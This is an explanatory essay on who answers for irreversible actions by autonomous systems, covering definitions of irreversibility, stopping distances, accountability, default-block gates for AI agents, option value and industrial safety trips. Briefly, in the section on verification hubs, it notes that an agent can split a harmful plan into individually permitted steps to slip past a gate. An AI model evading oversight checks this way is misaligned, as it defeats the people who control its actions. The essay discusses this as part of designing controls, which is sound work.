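# Accountability for irreversible actions taken by autonomous systems

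## What makes an action irreversible, and what does it mean to answer for it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out an action without a person deciding on that particular action. It can be as simple as a relay that cuts a power line when the current passes a set value, or as complex as a driverless car or a software agent built on a language model. Such systems brake vehicles, disconnect customers, settle trades, stop benefit payments and delete data, and sometimes nobody can put the result right. Engineers, lawyers, scholars of public administration and AI researchers all write about who should answer for those actions, but they often use the same words for different things, especially "irreversible" and "accountable".

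In a hypothetical case, a housing association uses software to find abandoned flats. The software confuses two tenants with the same name and marks the wrong flat as empty. If it can only add the flat to an officer's list, the officer rings the tenant, who answers, and the officer removes the entry. If the software can end tenancies by itself, the same mistake leads it to end the tenancy, order a clearance firm and offer the flat to the next family on the waiting list. The tenant comes home from three weeks in hospital to find strangers in the flat and the furniture and photographs at the tip.

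### Irreversible for whom?

An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects soon enough, and at a low enough cost, to help the people affected. A two-hour power cut is a nuisance to most households but may kill someone on a home ventilator, even though the electricity comes back for both. A court might give an evicted tenant the flat back after two years of litigation, but that doesn't help someone who needs somewhere to sleep in the meantime and cannot pay a lawyer. For the housing association, money can fix almost everything that went wrong.

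Definitions written for AI agents mostly treat irreversibility from the operator's point of view. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, counts an effect as irreversible when that software cannot restore the earlier state on its own. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also considers time and cost. It defines an action as having side effects if the action changes something external, such as a ledger or a legal commitment, and the agent alone cannot reverse the change instantly and at no cost within limits set by a contract. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses the "saga" from database engineering, which is a long transaction in which steps have matching steps that cancel them. It calls an action irreversible only if no cancelling step exists or the cost of that step is prohibitive.

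By that last definition, the eviction might well count as reversible, since the association could rehouse the tenant and pay for the furniture at a cost it could bear, though the tenant would hardly say the eviction had been reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) distinguishes restoration, which puts the earlier state back, from compensation, which leaves some difference behind. Even in this scheme, though, the remaining difference has to be acceptable to the "principal", meaning the actor whose powers of recovery are being assessed, and the tenant has no say.

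They set three strict conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must already have the power to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may record the earlier state in full without giving anyone the power to restore it. If the third condition is broken, no later engineering can fix it, because a backup does not make people forget what they have read. In the example of the flat, that condition fails as soon as the new family signs.

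Waghmare and Sufi also ran small experiments on local files and databases, and found that undoing an agent's action can itself cause lasting damage. Suppose an agent edits a file and a colleague then adds a paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit returns the file to its earlier state, but also deletes the colleague's paragraph. Deleting a database table that an agent created can likewise destroy a row that another person has since added.

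People also disagree about what counts as undone. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings of how reversible various software tools are. Sufi's ratings matched the drafts in 75 cases and were more severe in 67. These figures are weak evidence about accuracy, since Sufi approved most of the new ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The reasons for the mismatches are more useful, and included different assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen the result and who would be able to carry out the recovery.

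Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists what should count towards "irreversible": a need to rebuild physical infrastructure; the loss of specialised equipment that is not readily available; contamination of water, soil or air; essential records that nobody can reliably restore; and a rail junction or substation that takes years to replace. An operator could reverse several of these with enough time and money, so the Commission's use of the word includes disruptions that are merely very slow and expensive to reverse. That seems right, since people who need water or hospital records live through the delay. Under the draft, providers should also file an initial report if they do not yet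 know whether the disruption is irreversible.

### Physical, institutional and social permanence

What stands in the way of undoing an action varies, and it helps to separate three kinds of obstacle.

Physical irreversibility is the obvious kind. It occurs when a body or an object has changed and nobody can change it back, as with an injury, a wrecked turbine or the photographs at the tip.

Institutional irreversibility comes from rules. A number in a bank's ledger is easy to change, but if the law treats a payment as final, the sender can get the money back only through a new payment from the recipient, who may refuse or may have gone bankrupt. Similarly, in the housing case, the old key still opens the door, but the lease gives the new family a right to be there.

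An action can be socially irreversible because of what other people learn from it or what happens to someone before it is corrected. An agency can correct a false record of fraud in a second, but the correction does not restore the job that the person lost over it, or the home they lost with the job. Waghmare and Sufi give the mild example of a public message that readers remember after its author deletes it.

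One action can produce all three, and a remedy for one does not fix the others. Replacing broken parts does not repair a reputation. A court can sometimes set aside a lease or a payment, but doing so takes it away from someone who relied on it.

Whether a system acts on the physical world is a poor guide to whether anyone can undo what it does. In *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2018) write that mistakes by robots, drones, vehicles and industrial controls are "always permanent", unlike mistakes in information systems, because nobody can roll the world back to the last known good state. If "permanent" means only that the event will always have happened, a database entry is permanent too. As a claim about effects, theirs is too strong. A conveyor belt that stops for no reason can often start again with a few minutes lost, while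 some effects of information systems are irreversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* gives a sent email, a post in a public channel and a blockchain transaction as its standard examples. Kacianka and Pretschner's underlying reason is right, though it applies to email as well: these systems work alongside other systems that nobody listed in advance, so the effects spread beyond what any one operator can restore.

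### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment when anyone or anything can still stop the action. It comes before the harm by however long stopping takes.

A braking car gives the plainest calculation. The distance it needs is the distance it covers before the brakes bite, plus the distance it covers while slowing down:

*d = vt + v² / 2a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking starts and *a* the deceleration. As an illustration, take a car at 13.4 m/s (about 48 km/h, or 30 mph) with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s². It covers 13.4 × 0.5 = 6.7 m during the delay and 13.4² / 14 ≈ 12.8 m while braking, about 19.5 m in all. If a pedestrian is standing 15 m ahead when the system decides to brake, the car will reach the pedestrian. No improvement in that decision, at that moment, prevents contact. (Swerving might, and has a last moment of its own.)

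The decision still matters to the pedestrian, because a system past the point of no return can still reduce some harms it can no longer prevent. With 15 m available, the car has 8.3 m left for braking after the delay. On the same assumptions, it reaches the pedestrian at about 8 m/s instead of 13.4 m/s, with roughly a third of the energy.

The formula also shows how much of the outcome was determined earlier. Halving the speed reduces the distance to about 6.6 m. Lengthening the delay to 1.5 s, perhaps because the system first alerts a person, increases it to about 33 m. The engineers who chose the sensors and the managers who approved the speed on that street had already determined, within limits, where the last chance to stop would be, so an investigation that looks only at the final second will miss their role.

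Actions outside traffic usually become irreversible at a particular moment, though there is rarely a formula for finding it. An email becomes irreversible when it leaves the server, and a transfer does at the time of day when the payment system's rules make it final. Longer actions have several such moments. The association's staff could have reopened the tenancy until the new family signed, and could have saved the furniture until the clearance firm emptied its lorry.

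### From proposal to change

To say who could have stopped an action, one has to say how far it had got. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, separate five stages that descriptions of automated systems often run together:

1. Proposal: someone or something puts forward a request.
2. Authorisation: a person or a set of rules permits it.
3. Command: a component turns the request into an instruction that a machine can act on.
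4. Attempt: the instruction reaches a boundary that can accept or refuse it, such as a bank's payment interface or a safety interlock.
5. Change: the state of the world alters, or it does not.

A bank transfer shows why we need separate terms for whether an action was permitted and whether it happened. Suppose a company's software agent proposes to pay a supplier €40,000. The company's policy service approves the payment, but the bank refuses it because the account details do not match, so no money moves. An hour later, someone with an administrator's password makes the same payment through a maintenance interface not meant for payments. The supplier now has the money, although no one authorised this payment. A log entry of "approved" would mislead an investigator about the first event, and "refused" would mislead them about the second, because a refusal proves only that an action failed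 by the route on which it was refused.

Wu and colleagues warn that a workflow with several steps may make one of its changes before ending in an error message, so each change needs its own check. The housing software, for example, might close a tenancy and then crash while ordering the clearance. They also hold that reversing a change later does not erase the fact that it occurred, which is a good reason to keep corrected errors in the record.

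The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It comes from a security company that applies the method to its own protocol, and its cases are constructed models, not observed incidents. The five stages do not depend on any of that, because they are a way of sorting events. They fit the housing case without adjustment. One program proposed, authorised and commanded the action, and nothing at the boundary could refuse it. In such a system, the stages may together take less than a second, which leaves no time for a person who is supposed to step in "before execution" to do so.

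### Accountable, responsible, liable

The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without all of these elements, the arrangement is weaker than accountability. An association that publishes its error rates is transparent, but publishing them does not oblige anyone to examine them. If a committee can question the director but cannot act on the answers, the director has done little more than provide information. The consequences need not be formal penalties. Bovens chose the broader term "consequences" partly to include ombudsmen,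 who often lack the power to punish but still obtain redress.

Accountability in this sense comes after the action. The later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* agrees that it "basically takes place ex post". This is a weakness for irreversible actions, since the forum meets when the action can no longer be undone. Bovens offers a partial answer, which is that people who expect hard questions adjust what they do beforehand. But this works only on someone who has something to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that an AI system has no career or professional standing at stake. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but the institutional consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

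So the actor who answers for the lost flat is a person or an organisation, and most of the conduct they must explain took place weeks or years before the eviction. Someone gave the software the power to end tenancies, and someone decided that a matching name was enough evidence. Those people are often hard to find. Bovens discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Forums often respond by holding the whole organisation, or its head, to account. Bovens was writing about officials and European institutions; software also involves vendors and data suppliers.

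Computer scientists often use the word "accountability" more narrowly. Kacianka and Pretschner treat it as a property of a system that lets an investigator uncover the causes of an event. In their example, a self-driving Uber car's fatal collision with a pedestrian, accountability means explaining the chain of events and does not automatically imply that Uber or the safety driver is liable. In Bovens's terms, this explanation gives the forum the information it needs but does not settle who has to face the forum.

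Moral responsibility, by contrast, concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise, given what they knew and could control. It doesn't depend on anyone asking them to answer for what they did. An officer who noticed that the software confused tenants but said nothing is to blame even if no committee finds out. What philosophers call the responsibility gap concerns whether anyone has enough knowledge and control to deserve blame when a learning system goes wrong.

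Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Some legal rules require no fault, so a person can be liable without having done anything blameworthy, and a blameworthy person can escape liability. The association might pay for the furniture while its director never has to explain anything, or the director might face a public hearing and legally owe the tenant nothing. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish compensation from restoration, and a damages award after an irreversible action is compensation because it provides money without undoing the loss.

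A forum that does get to ask questions can ask about both decision quality and execution legitimacy, terms taken from *LERA* (Liu, 2026), a proposal for the design of automated systems. Decision quality is how well the chosen action fits the goals and the information available at the time. It is separate from the outcome, since a sound choice can still end badly. Execution legitimacy is whether the system was entitled to carry out the action, which requires that it had authorisation, stayed within its scope and met the required conditions. In the housing case, execution legitimacy depends on whether anyone had given the software the power to end a tenancy, and under what conditions, whatever the data showed about the flat.

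## Why is a good decision not enough to justify an irreversible action?

Suppose a tenant left months ago without telling anyone, and the housing association's software correctly marks the flat as empty. That is a good decision, but the software may still not be entitled to end the tenancy, order the clearance and re-let the flat. The law may require a written notice first, or the board may have kept that power for a senior officer. If the software acts anyway, being right about the flat doesn't make up for the missing notice or authority. Conversely, an officer with full authority can follow every step of the procedure and still end the wrong tenancy.

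Most people would accept that a good decision is not enough to justify an irreversible action. Liu makes a stronger claim in LERA, the proposal that supplied the terms "decision quality" and "execution legitimacy". Liu argues that for irreversible actions, entitlement to act matters more than the quality of the decision, and that designers should build systems that cannot act until someone has established that entitlement. As systems move from advising to acting, Liu writes, accountability "shifts from decision quality to execution legitimacy".

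### The argument for a gate

LERA consists of two axioms and a design. The argument behind them is easier to test as a list of premises:

1. Automated systems now carry out actions as well as recommending them, and nobody can undo some of those actions.
2. Once such an action has happened, explanation and correction come too late, so control has to come first.
3. Whether to act at all is a separate question from which action is best. LERA's word for the answer to the first question is "judgment", and it treats the second as optimisation.
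4. Judgment controls a system only if it comes before the action and nothing can go around it.
5. Most present systems fail that test, because they act unless someone intervenes.
6. For now, only people and the institutions they run can bear responsibility for irreversible consequences.

Liu concludes that a system with irreversible effects should be unable to act until an accountable judgment releases it.

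The first axiom is that execution depends on permission, not capability, so making a model more accurate gives it no more right to act. The second is that execution must result from a judgment, not just come after it. Suppose the housing software requests an officer's approval, waits ten minutes and then ends the tenancy whether or not the officer has replied. This violates the second axiom because the eviction doesn't depend on the officer's answer.

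The design has two parts. A judgment layer takes in algorithmic analysis, rules and human views, and produces a single signal about whether the action may go ahead, but it cannot act. A governance gate blocks every route to execution until it receives a valid signal from the judgment layer. This arrangement is called default-block, meaning that an action proceeds only if something permits it. Under the alternative, default-execute, an action proceeds unless someone stops it.

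Liu puts most familiar safeguards in the second group. Many systems with a human reviewer can proceed without the reviewer, staff in a hurry can skip an approval or record it afterwards, and an emergency stop works only once the action has begun. Liu compares the gate to a circuit breaker, which carries no current until it closes. The comparison fits poorly because a breaker normally stays closed and opens when something goes wrong, so it is a default-execute device.

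Premise 2 follows from the meaning of "irreversible", but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion, because a careful decision also comes before the action. If the system always decided well, the gate would only add delay. The argument also needs the premise that nobody can tell from the decision alone whether it is good.

There is good reason to believe that premise, because the quality of a decision depends on the information available at the time. The housing software could use its records perfectly and still not detect that a tenant is in hospital, because no record shows it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) makes the same point about software agents. An agent may choose the right tool and enter plausible values, but whether the action is correct can depend on a fact that the software monitoring the agent has no access to, such as whether a doctor's licence is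 still valid. Better reasoning about the same records will not reveal that fact, so someone has to check it.

Premise 6 fits the design less well. Liu doesn't specify who or what performs the judgment, and is concerned with whether it takes effect rather than whether it is correct. A careless approval is therefore enough to let the action proceed. LERA would require somebody to approve the eviction, but that person might have approved two hundred others the same morning and given this one little thought.

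### Conditions that nothing can outweigh

LERA does not specify what the gate should check. *Establishing Structural Execution Boundaries for Irreversible AI Actions* (Liu, 2026) later added the World Reliability Ruleset, a set of constraints that apply after the judgment. Violating any one of them blocks the action, and neither urgency nor a superior's approval can override the block. The ruleset could therefore stop an action that a person with authority had already released through LERA's gate.

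Liu argues that a good decision is not enough, since some outcomes are unacceptable "not because they are likely, but because they are possible". This argument rejects expected value, the method of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Liu also points out that rare failures add up when a system acts often. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, then 10,000 independent actions have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. That is a good reason to assess a system's actions together, instead of approving each because its own risk looks small. But the benefits of 10,000 actions add up as well, so the accumulated risk isn't a reason to stop weighing harms against benefits.

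Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, gives this kind of rule a more exact form and calls it Right-to-Act. Let *a* be a proposed action and *C₁* to *Cₙ* the required conditions. Each condition has the value 1 if the action meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

*D(a)* = ALLOW if *C₁(a)* = *C₂(a)* = … = *Cₙ(a)* = 1

*D(a)* = NON-ACTION otherwise

A working system may decline to act and instead postpone the action, pass it to a person or ask for more information. Lavi calls the rule "non-compensatory" because a strong result on one condition cannot make up for failing another.

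Many automated systems use a weighted score instead. They measure several signals *x₁* to *xₘ*, give each a weight, and act if the total reaches a threshold *θ*:

*S(a)* = *w₁x₁(a)* + *w₂x₂(a)* + … + *wₘxₘ(a)* ≥ *θ*

The score and Right-to-Act are not equivalent because they can disagree about the same action. If an action fails one required condition but the other signals are strong enough to reach the threshold by themselves, the score allows it and Right-to-Act blocks it. Lavi adds that no choice of weights can fix the score unless it turns the score into a hard constraint.

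The paper's example is an online platform whose software proposes to disable a user's account immediately because of repeated automated flags, a resemblance to known malicious behaviour, high confidence from the model, and earlier suspicious activity. Lavi gives no figures, so this illustration assumes that each signal runs from 0 to 1, all four count equally, and the platform disables an account when the average reaches 0.7. Signals of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.75 average 0.85, so the platform disables the account.

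Suppose the platform also requires someone to verify the context. A hacker may have taken over the user's device, or a group of people may have agreed to report the account. Either could trigger several of the signals without the user doing anything wrong. Under Right-to-Act, the software cannot disable the account until someone has checked, so it passes the case on or requests information. This example is persuasive because the signals may share a single cause, and a tenth report from the same group would raise the score without adding new evidence about the user.

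These are conceptual preprints by independent researchers. Neither Liu nor Lavi tested the proposals or showed that systems built this way do less harm. The account suspension is an invented case, and the paper doesn't explain how to implement the rule, partly to avoid disclosing a proprietary method.

### Older versions of the same idea

Liu presents LERA as defining a role that existing system architectures have not formally described, but computer security has had most of that role for half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that engineers still use. One is "fail-safe defaults", which means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice and correct, because if an administrator forgets to add a permission, a user complains and the administrator adds it.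 If the system allowed access by default, a forgotten prohibition would let the wrong person in, possibly without anyone noticing.

Another principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* is "complete mediation", which requires the system to check the authority for every access to every object. This is similar to LERA's gate on every route. A single check at entry is not enough, because permissions change and a person allowed into a building may not be allowed to open the safe. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control system for software agents, makes the same criticism of identity systems that give an agent credentials and then let it act without checking each action.

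Saltzer and Schroeder also define a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that a person can judge whether the access is necessary. LERA's judgment layer is very nearly the same idea, but LERA applies it to physical and social actions, where a refusal can itself do serious damage.

Public law has a similar rule. A public body has only the powers that the law gives it, and an act beyond them is *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). A court can hold such an act invalid however sensible it was. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991), the House of Lords held that English local councils had no power to enter into interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of interest payments for another. A swap was unlawful even if it was a prudent way to manage a council's debt.

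The rule that a good result does not make up for missing authority protects the people who were entitled to decide or to have a hearing. Without it, limits on power would bind only the officials who made mistakes, and nobody would know which officials those were until after they had acted.

The swaps case also shows that declaring an act invalid does not by itself undo its effects. The banks and councils had already exchanged large sums, and they spent years litigating who had to pay what back. After an eviction, a court can declare the act invalid but may be unable to recover the photographs. A gate checks authority before the act, when a refusal can still prevent the harm.

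Courts still consider the quality of a decision as well as whether the official had authority to make it. English judges can set aside a decision that was within an official's powers if no reasonable official could have made it. The law therefore treats authority as necessary but not sufficient, so describing a "shift" from quality to authority overstates the change.

### Testing the argument

The non-equivalence theorem is nearly true by definition. It assumes that a condition is required and that the score can reach its threshold without that condition, so the score can allow something the rule forbids. A score can be designed to avoid this flaw. In the account case, suppose each of the four signals has a weight of 1, verification has a weight of 3, and the threshold is 5. The signals can contribute at most 4, so the platform can never disable an account without verification, but the four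 signals can still make up for one another.

Lavi could correctly reply that this score has become a hard constraint, which the paper allows for, but that reduces the theorem to a point about labels. The theorem is more useful as a way to check a score that is already in use. For each condition that people regard as essential, the platform's engineers could take a few minutes to add up the most that all the other signals could contribute. If the total reaches the threshold, the system can act even when that condition is not met.

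A bigger problem is that someone has to choose the conditions. Lavi acknowledges that the paper does not explain how to select or calibrate them. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the organisation remains responsible for deciding which actions need checks and whether the rules are correct. In the housing case, the condition "the name matches the tenancy record" would have missed the mix-up between two tenants, while "an officer has spoken to the tenant or visited twice" would probably have caught it. The gate's protection therefore still depends on the quality of a decision, namely which condition to use. Many conditions also involve a matter of degree, because "sufficient context", for example, becomes a yes-or-no condition only when someone decides how much context is sufficient.

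A defender of the gate could answer that choosing a condition differs from applying it. The association can choose its conditions months ahead, consult tenants and test the conditions on old cases to see who would have been evicted. A board or an auditor can question the choice before anyone is evicted. The software decides in an instant, using only what is in the record. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a badly chosen condition fails the same way every time, but it shows that scrutiny is most useful when the conditions are being chosen.

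A standard based on what is merely possible is hard to apply to ordinary activities. The rules in Liu (2026), *WRS*, require a system to block a movement before it starts if nobody could physically undo it, and they do not accept emergency braking as a reason to go ahead. Another rule requires a block when the system cannot establish the path of someone who has come within its safety margin. Taken literally, these rules forbid driving, because every moving car has inertia and no driver knows for certain what a pedestrian will do next.

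Liu partly accepts this, writing that the ruleset does not guarantee "liveness or system availability" and that a permanently blocked system reflects a choice to prioritize avoiding irreversible harm. But a city would not be safer if its ambulance system were permanently blocked for that reason.

The ruleset could avoid this result by replacing "no possible harm" with a condition that a system can meet, such as requiring a car to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. With the braking figures used earlier (a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s²), a car with 15 m of clear road could travel at up to about 11.4 m/s, or 41 km/h. This is still a yes-or-no condition, so a passenger's hurry cannot outweigh it. However, a child can still run out 5 m ahead. Whoever wrote the rule accepted that risk because people need to travel, so they weighed the probabilities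 when they wrote it instead of leaving the car to weigh them at every junction.

Blocking an action can also do irreversible harm. A patient can die while a machine waits for permission to change a dose. Liu's ruleset allows for this in one case. If a patient's readings are unreliable, it blocks new treatment based on them but keeps basic life support running in a cautious mode. The rules for infrastructure have no such provision. In an example about a power grid under heavy load, the system must not carry out a planned switching operation if it cannot rule out a spreading failure, even for the sake of short-term stability. Leaving the load where it is might also cause a failure, and the rules give the operator no way to compare the two dangers.

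A person who insists may act outside the ruleset, but then that person or their organisation bears all the responsibility. This creates a bad incentive, because an engineer who overrides a block to prevent a blackout answers for everything that follows, while one who leaves the block in place and lets the blackout happen can cite the rules in their defence.

One can defend default-block against this objection if each system has a safe state, a condition it can stay in while an action is blocked. For the housing software, the safe state is to leave the tenant alone, which costs the association a few weeks' rent if the flat is empty. For a ventilator, it is to keep ventilating. Industrial safety interlocks depend on the same idea. Where no safe state exists, people can give authority in advance. A hospital can authorise an implanted defibrillator to deliver a shock when it detects a dangerous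 heart rhythm, so nobody has to approve each shock. The device then acts by default with authority it already has, so one can accept the demand for authority without accepting default-block everywhere.

### Option value

Economists have another explanation of why irreversible actions need special care. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop a natural area. If people preserve the area this year, they can still develop it next year, when they may know more about its value. Developing it this year can't be undone, so it gives up the chance to use what they learn later. The value of that chance, now usually called option value, matters even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. In the same year, Claude Henry showed in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* that replacing uncertain outcomes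 with their averages can bias a decision towards the irreversible choice.

On this view a good decision is enough, as long as it takes account of what waiting could reveal. As an illustration, suppose an action yields 100 with probability 0.95 and −1,500 with probability 0.05. Its expected value is:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,500 = 95 − 75 = 20

That is positive, so a simple calculation favours acting. But suppose that waiting costs 10 and reveals which outcome would follow. The decider can then act in the good case, for a net 90, and do nothing in the bad case, for a net −10. The expected value of waiting is:

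0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 10 = 85.5 − 0.5 = 85

Waiting is far better. Suppose instead that someone can repair the bad outcome, reducing the loss to 100. Acting at once is then worth 95 − 5 = 90, while waiting is still worth 85.

| | Act at once | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome is permanent (costs 1,500) | 20 | 85 |
| Bad outcome is repairable (costs 100) | 90 | 85 |

The probabilities are the same in both rows. Only the cost of the bad outcome has changed, and with it the right choice.

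The example has a simple general form. If *p* is the probability of the bad outcome, *L* is its cost and *c* is the cost of waiting, then waiting is better when *pL* is greater than *c*. For the permanent outcome, *pL* is 75 and *c* is 10. For the repairable one, *pL* is only 5. (This assumes that waiting reveals the truth and that the opportunity is still there afterwards.)

This calculation handles two of the earlier objections better than the ruleset does. It allows an action that could cause harm if the harm is unlikely enough. For example, if the harm would be a loss of 1,500 and waiting would lose 10, acting at once is better when the probability of harm is below about 0.67%. And if delay would kill a patient, the calculation weighs that death against the harm from acting.

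However, somebody has to supply the numbers for an option-value calculation. In the housing case, the association pays for the delay and the tenant suffers most of the loss. A wrongful eviction might cost the association 100 in compensation, while the loss to the tenant, including a home and every family photograph, might be 1,500. If the association enters its own figure, the calculation will favour evicting at once, even though the arithmetic is correct. Option value can be used to work out what follows from a given set of losses, but not who has the right to decide whose losses to include.

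### What a gate adds to the calculation

A gate can protect against a decision-maker that is wrong about its own reliability. Suppose the software estimates the probability of the bad outcome at 0.5%, when the true figure is 5%. From that estimate, it calculates that acting at once is worth 99.5 − 7.5 = 92 and waiting is worth 99.5 − 10 = 89.5. It therefore acts, although at the true probability acting is worth 20 and waiting is worth 85. More careful calculation would not prevent this mistake, because the error is in the initial estimate.

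A rule that always made the software wait would cost 2.5 if its estimate was right and save 65 if the true figure was 5%. If those are the only two possibilities, the rule is worth having when the chance that the estimate is wrong is above about 3.7%, and few organisations could honestly claim that the chance is lower than that for a new system.

This is a better defence of the gate than the one in the World Reliability Ruleset, and it relies on the expected-value reasoning that the ruleset rejects. It also explains what is right about the ruleset's axiom that constraints must not loosen as a system becomes more intelligent or more confident. Liu observes that a more capable system is also better at justifying its actions to itself, often with growing confidence. The software in the example would be confident too, but that shouldn't open the gate. A long record of correct decisions, if outsiders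 have checked it, would be evidence about the error rate, and people could reasonably use it to change the conditions.

A gate helps only if it adds information that the decider lacks. Salfeld-Nebgen's design is meant to guarantee this. The agent first declares a proposed action and receives a unique reference number for the request. It then collects signed statements from separate sources. Prescribing a controlled drug, for example, requires statements from the patient's records, a drug-interaction service and a licence register. Each statement carries the reference number and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse an old one. The agent also cannot forge a statement, because it does not hold the sources' signing keys. A hub checks the statements against a fixed policy and refuses the request unless they pass.

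Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but reports no trials, and acknowledges that a source can sign a false statement, a regulator can revoke a licence between the check and the prescription, and an agent can divide a harmful plan into steps that are each permissible. In the housing case, if the tenancy office and the rent office both rely on the register that confuses the two tenants, their signatures repeat the same mistake, and a visit to the flat would be better evidence than both.

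A gate can also give a person or body authority over the action. An expected-value calculation produces an answer but doesn't identify anyone who must defend it. To build a gate, an organisation has to decide before the action who sets the conditions and who may open it. Liu's ruleset makes this a separate condition, requiring an action to stay blocked if nobody can say clearly who is responsible for it. A forum in Bovens's sense then knows whom to call. Without such a rule, the data team can tell the forum after the eviction that it only produced a list, and the housing officers can reply that they only followed it.

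This is more useful when the authority is more specific. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that holds an authorisation a "principal" and describe it as the unit of accountability in a computer system, but their definitions also allow several people to share a principal. If the association's gate opens for anyone who logs in as "housing-team", and eleven people know the password, the record will show which account released the eviction but not which person did.

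## How do industrial plants decide whether a machine may act?

Refineries and chemical works use separate equipment to run a process and to stop it. A control system adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep production steady. A second system, called a safety instrumented system, measures a few quantities that can become dangerous, such as the pressure in a vessel. If one of them crosses a limit, this system forces the plant into a safe state, for example by shutting off the gas supply. It can't run the process, and it works the same way whether the control system's adjustments were good or bad.

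Industrial plants have one of the oldest working systems for separating the choice of an action from the permission to carry it out. Over decades of use, engineers have also learned how a block on an action can fail and the consequences of blocking one wrongly.

### One overpressure trip

Suppose a steel vessel normally holds gas at 20 bar and can safely hold 30. The control system reads the pressure from one sensor and moves an outlet valve to keep it at 20. If the sensor sticks at 19, the control system closes the valve a little to raise the pressure, gets the same reading, and closes it further. Gas keeps coming in and the real pressure climbs, even though each adjustment was reasonable given the reading.

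The safety system then stops the gas in four steps:

1. Three other pressure sensors, which the control system does not use, measure the vessel.
2. A small dedicated computer, the logic solver, compares each reading with a trip limit of 27 bar. Once two of the three exceed it, the logic solver cuts the current to a small electrical valve on a compressed-air line.
3. The air escapes. It had been holding a large shutdown valve on the gas inlet open against a spring, and the spring now closes that valve.
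4. The shutdown valve stays closed until an operator resets it, normally after someone has found the cause.

Suppose the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a second, the sensors and logic need one second, and the valve needs three. The pressure rises another 2 bar after reaching the limit, so a limit of 27 bar gives a peak of about 29. The highest limit that would still work is 28 bar. By choosing 27, the engineer left a margin of two seconds before the point of no return, in an emergency that might come fifteen years later.

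The design mixes default-execute and default-block. The control system needs no approval for each adjustment, but gas flows only while the safety system supplies current, so a cut cable or a power failure also stops the gas. In effect, the process has standing permission to run until the pressure gets too high. A gate like LERA's wouldn't work for a controller that moves a valve every second, but some interlocks do block by default at start-up. For example, a furnace burner can't light until fans have cleared out any leftover gas.

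### Who may weaken the protection?

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set the rules for most of this equipment. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Much of their text concerns people and procedures, because a well-designed trip can still fail if staff disable it or never test it.

IEC 61511 requires the control and safety systems to be separate enough that a failure in the control system does not compromise the safety system. If the vessel's safety system had relied on the stuck sensor, it would never have tripped. Separate hardware alone does not ensure independence, however. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, says engineers must judge a protection's independence relative to the other protections and a particular failure, by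 asking whether that failure could impair several protections through shared parts, services or operating conditions. The paper also warns against confusing diversity with independence. A pressure sensor and a temperature sensor are diverse, but if they share a power supply, its failure can disable both.

Technicians sometimes have to bypass a trip to repair a sensor. Under IEC 61511, the plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures give enough protection, such as an operator who watches a separate gauge and can shut the inlet by hand. Plants usually issue a permit that names the person who approved the bypass and sets when it ends.

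The standard also requires proof tests, because some failures give no sign. A shutdown valve that has stood open for a year may have seized, and nobody will know until they try to close it. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed, and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate high-level switch that should have stopped the filling did not work. The switch's test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The people who installed and used the switch did not understand what the padlock was for, and nobody had fitted one. In 2010 a court fined five companies, including the site's operator, the switch's designer and its installer.

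Finally, the organisation must identify who is responsible for each safety task and make sure they are competent to do it. At least one senior person from outside the design team must help assess the system. IEC 61508 calls for assessors to be more independent when the possible consequences are worse, ranging from a different person to a different organisation. An investigator who asks why the vessel burst can therefore expect to find out who was responsible for the 27 bar limit, the last test and any bypass, provided the plant kept honest records.

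### How often does the trip fail?

The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines it as a measure of performance in terms of the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the function does not work when the plant needs it. For functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the levels are:

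| Level | Chance of failing on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
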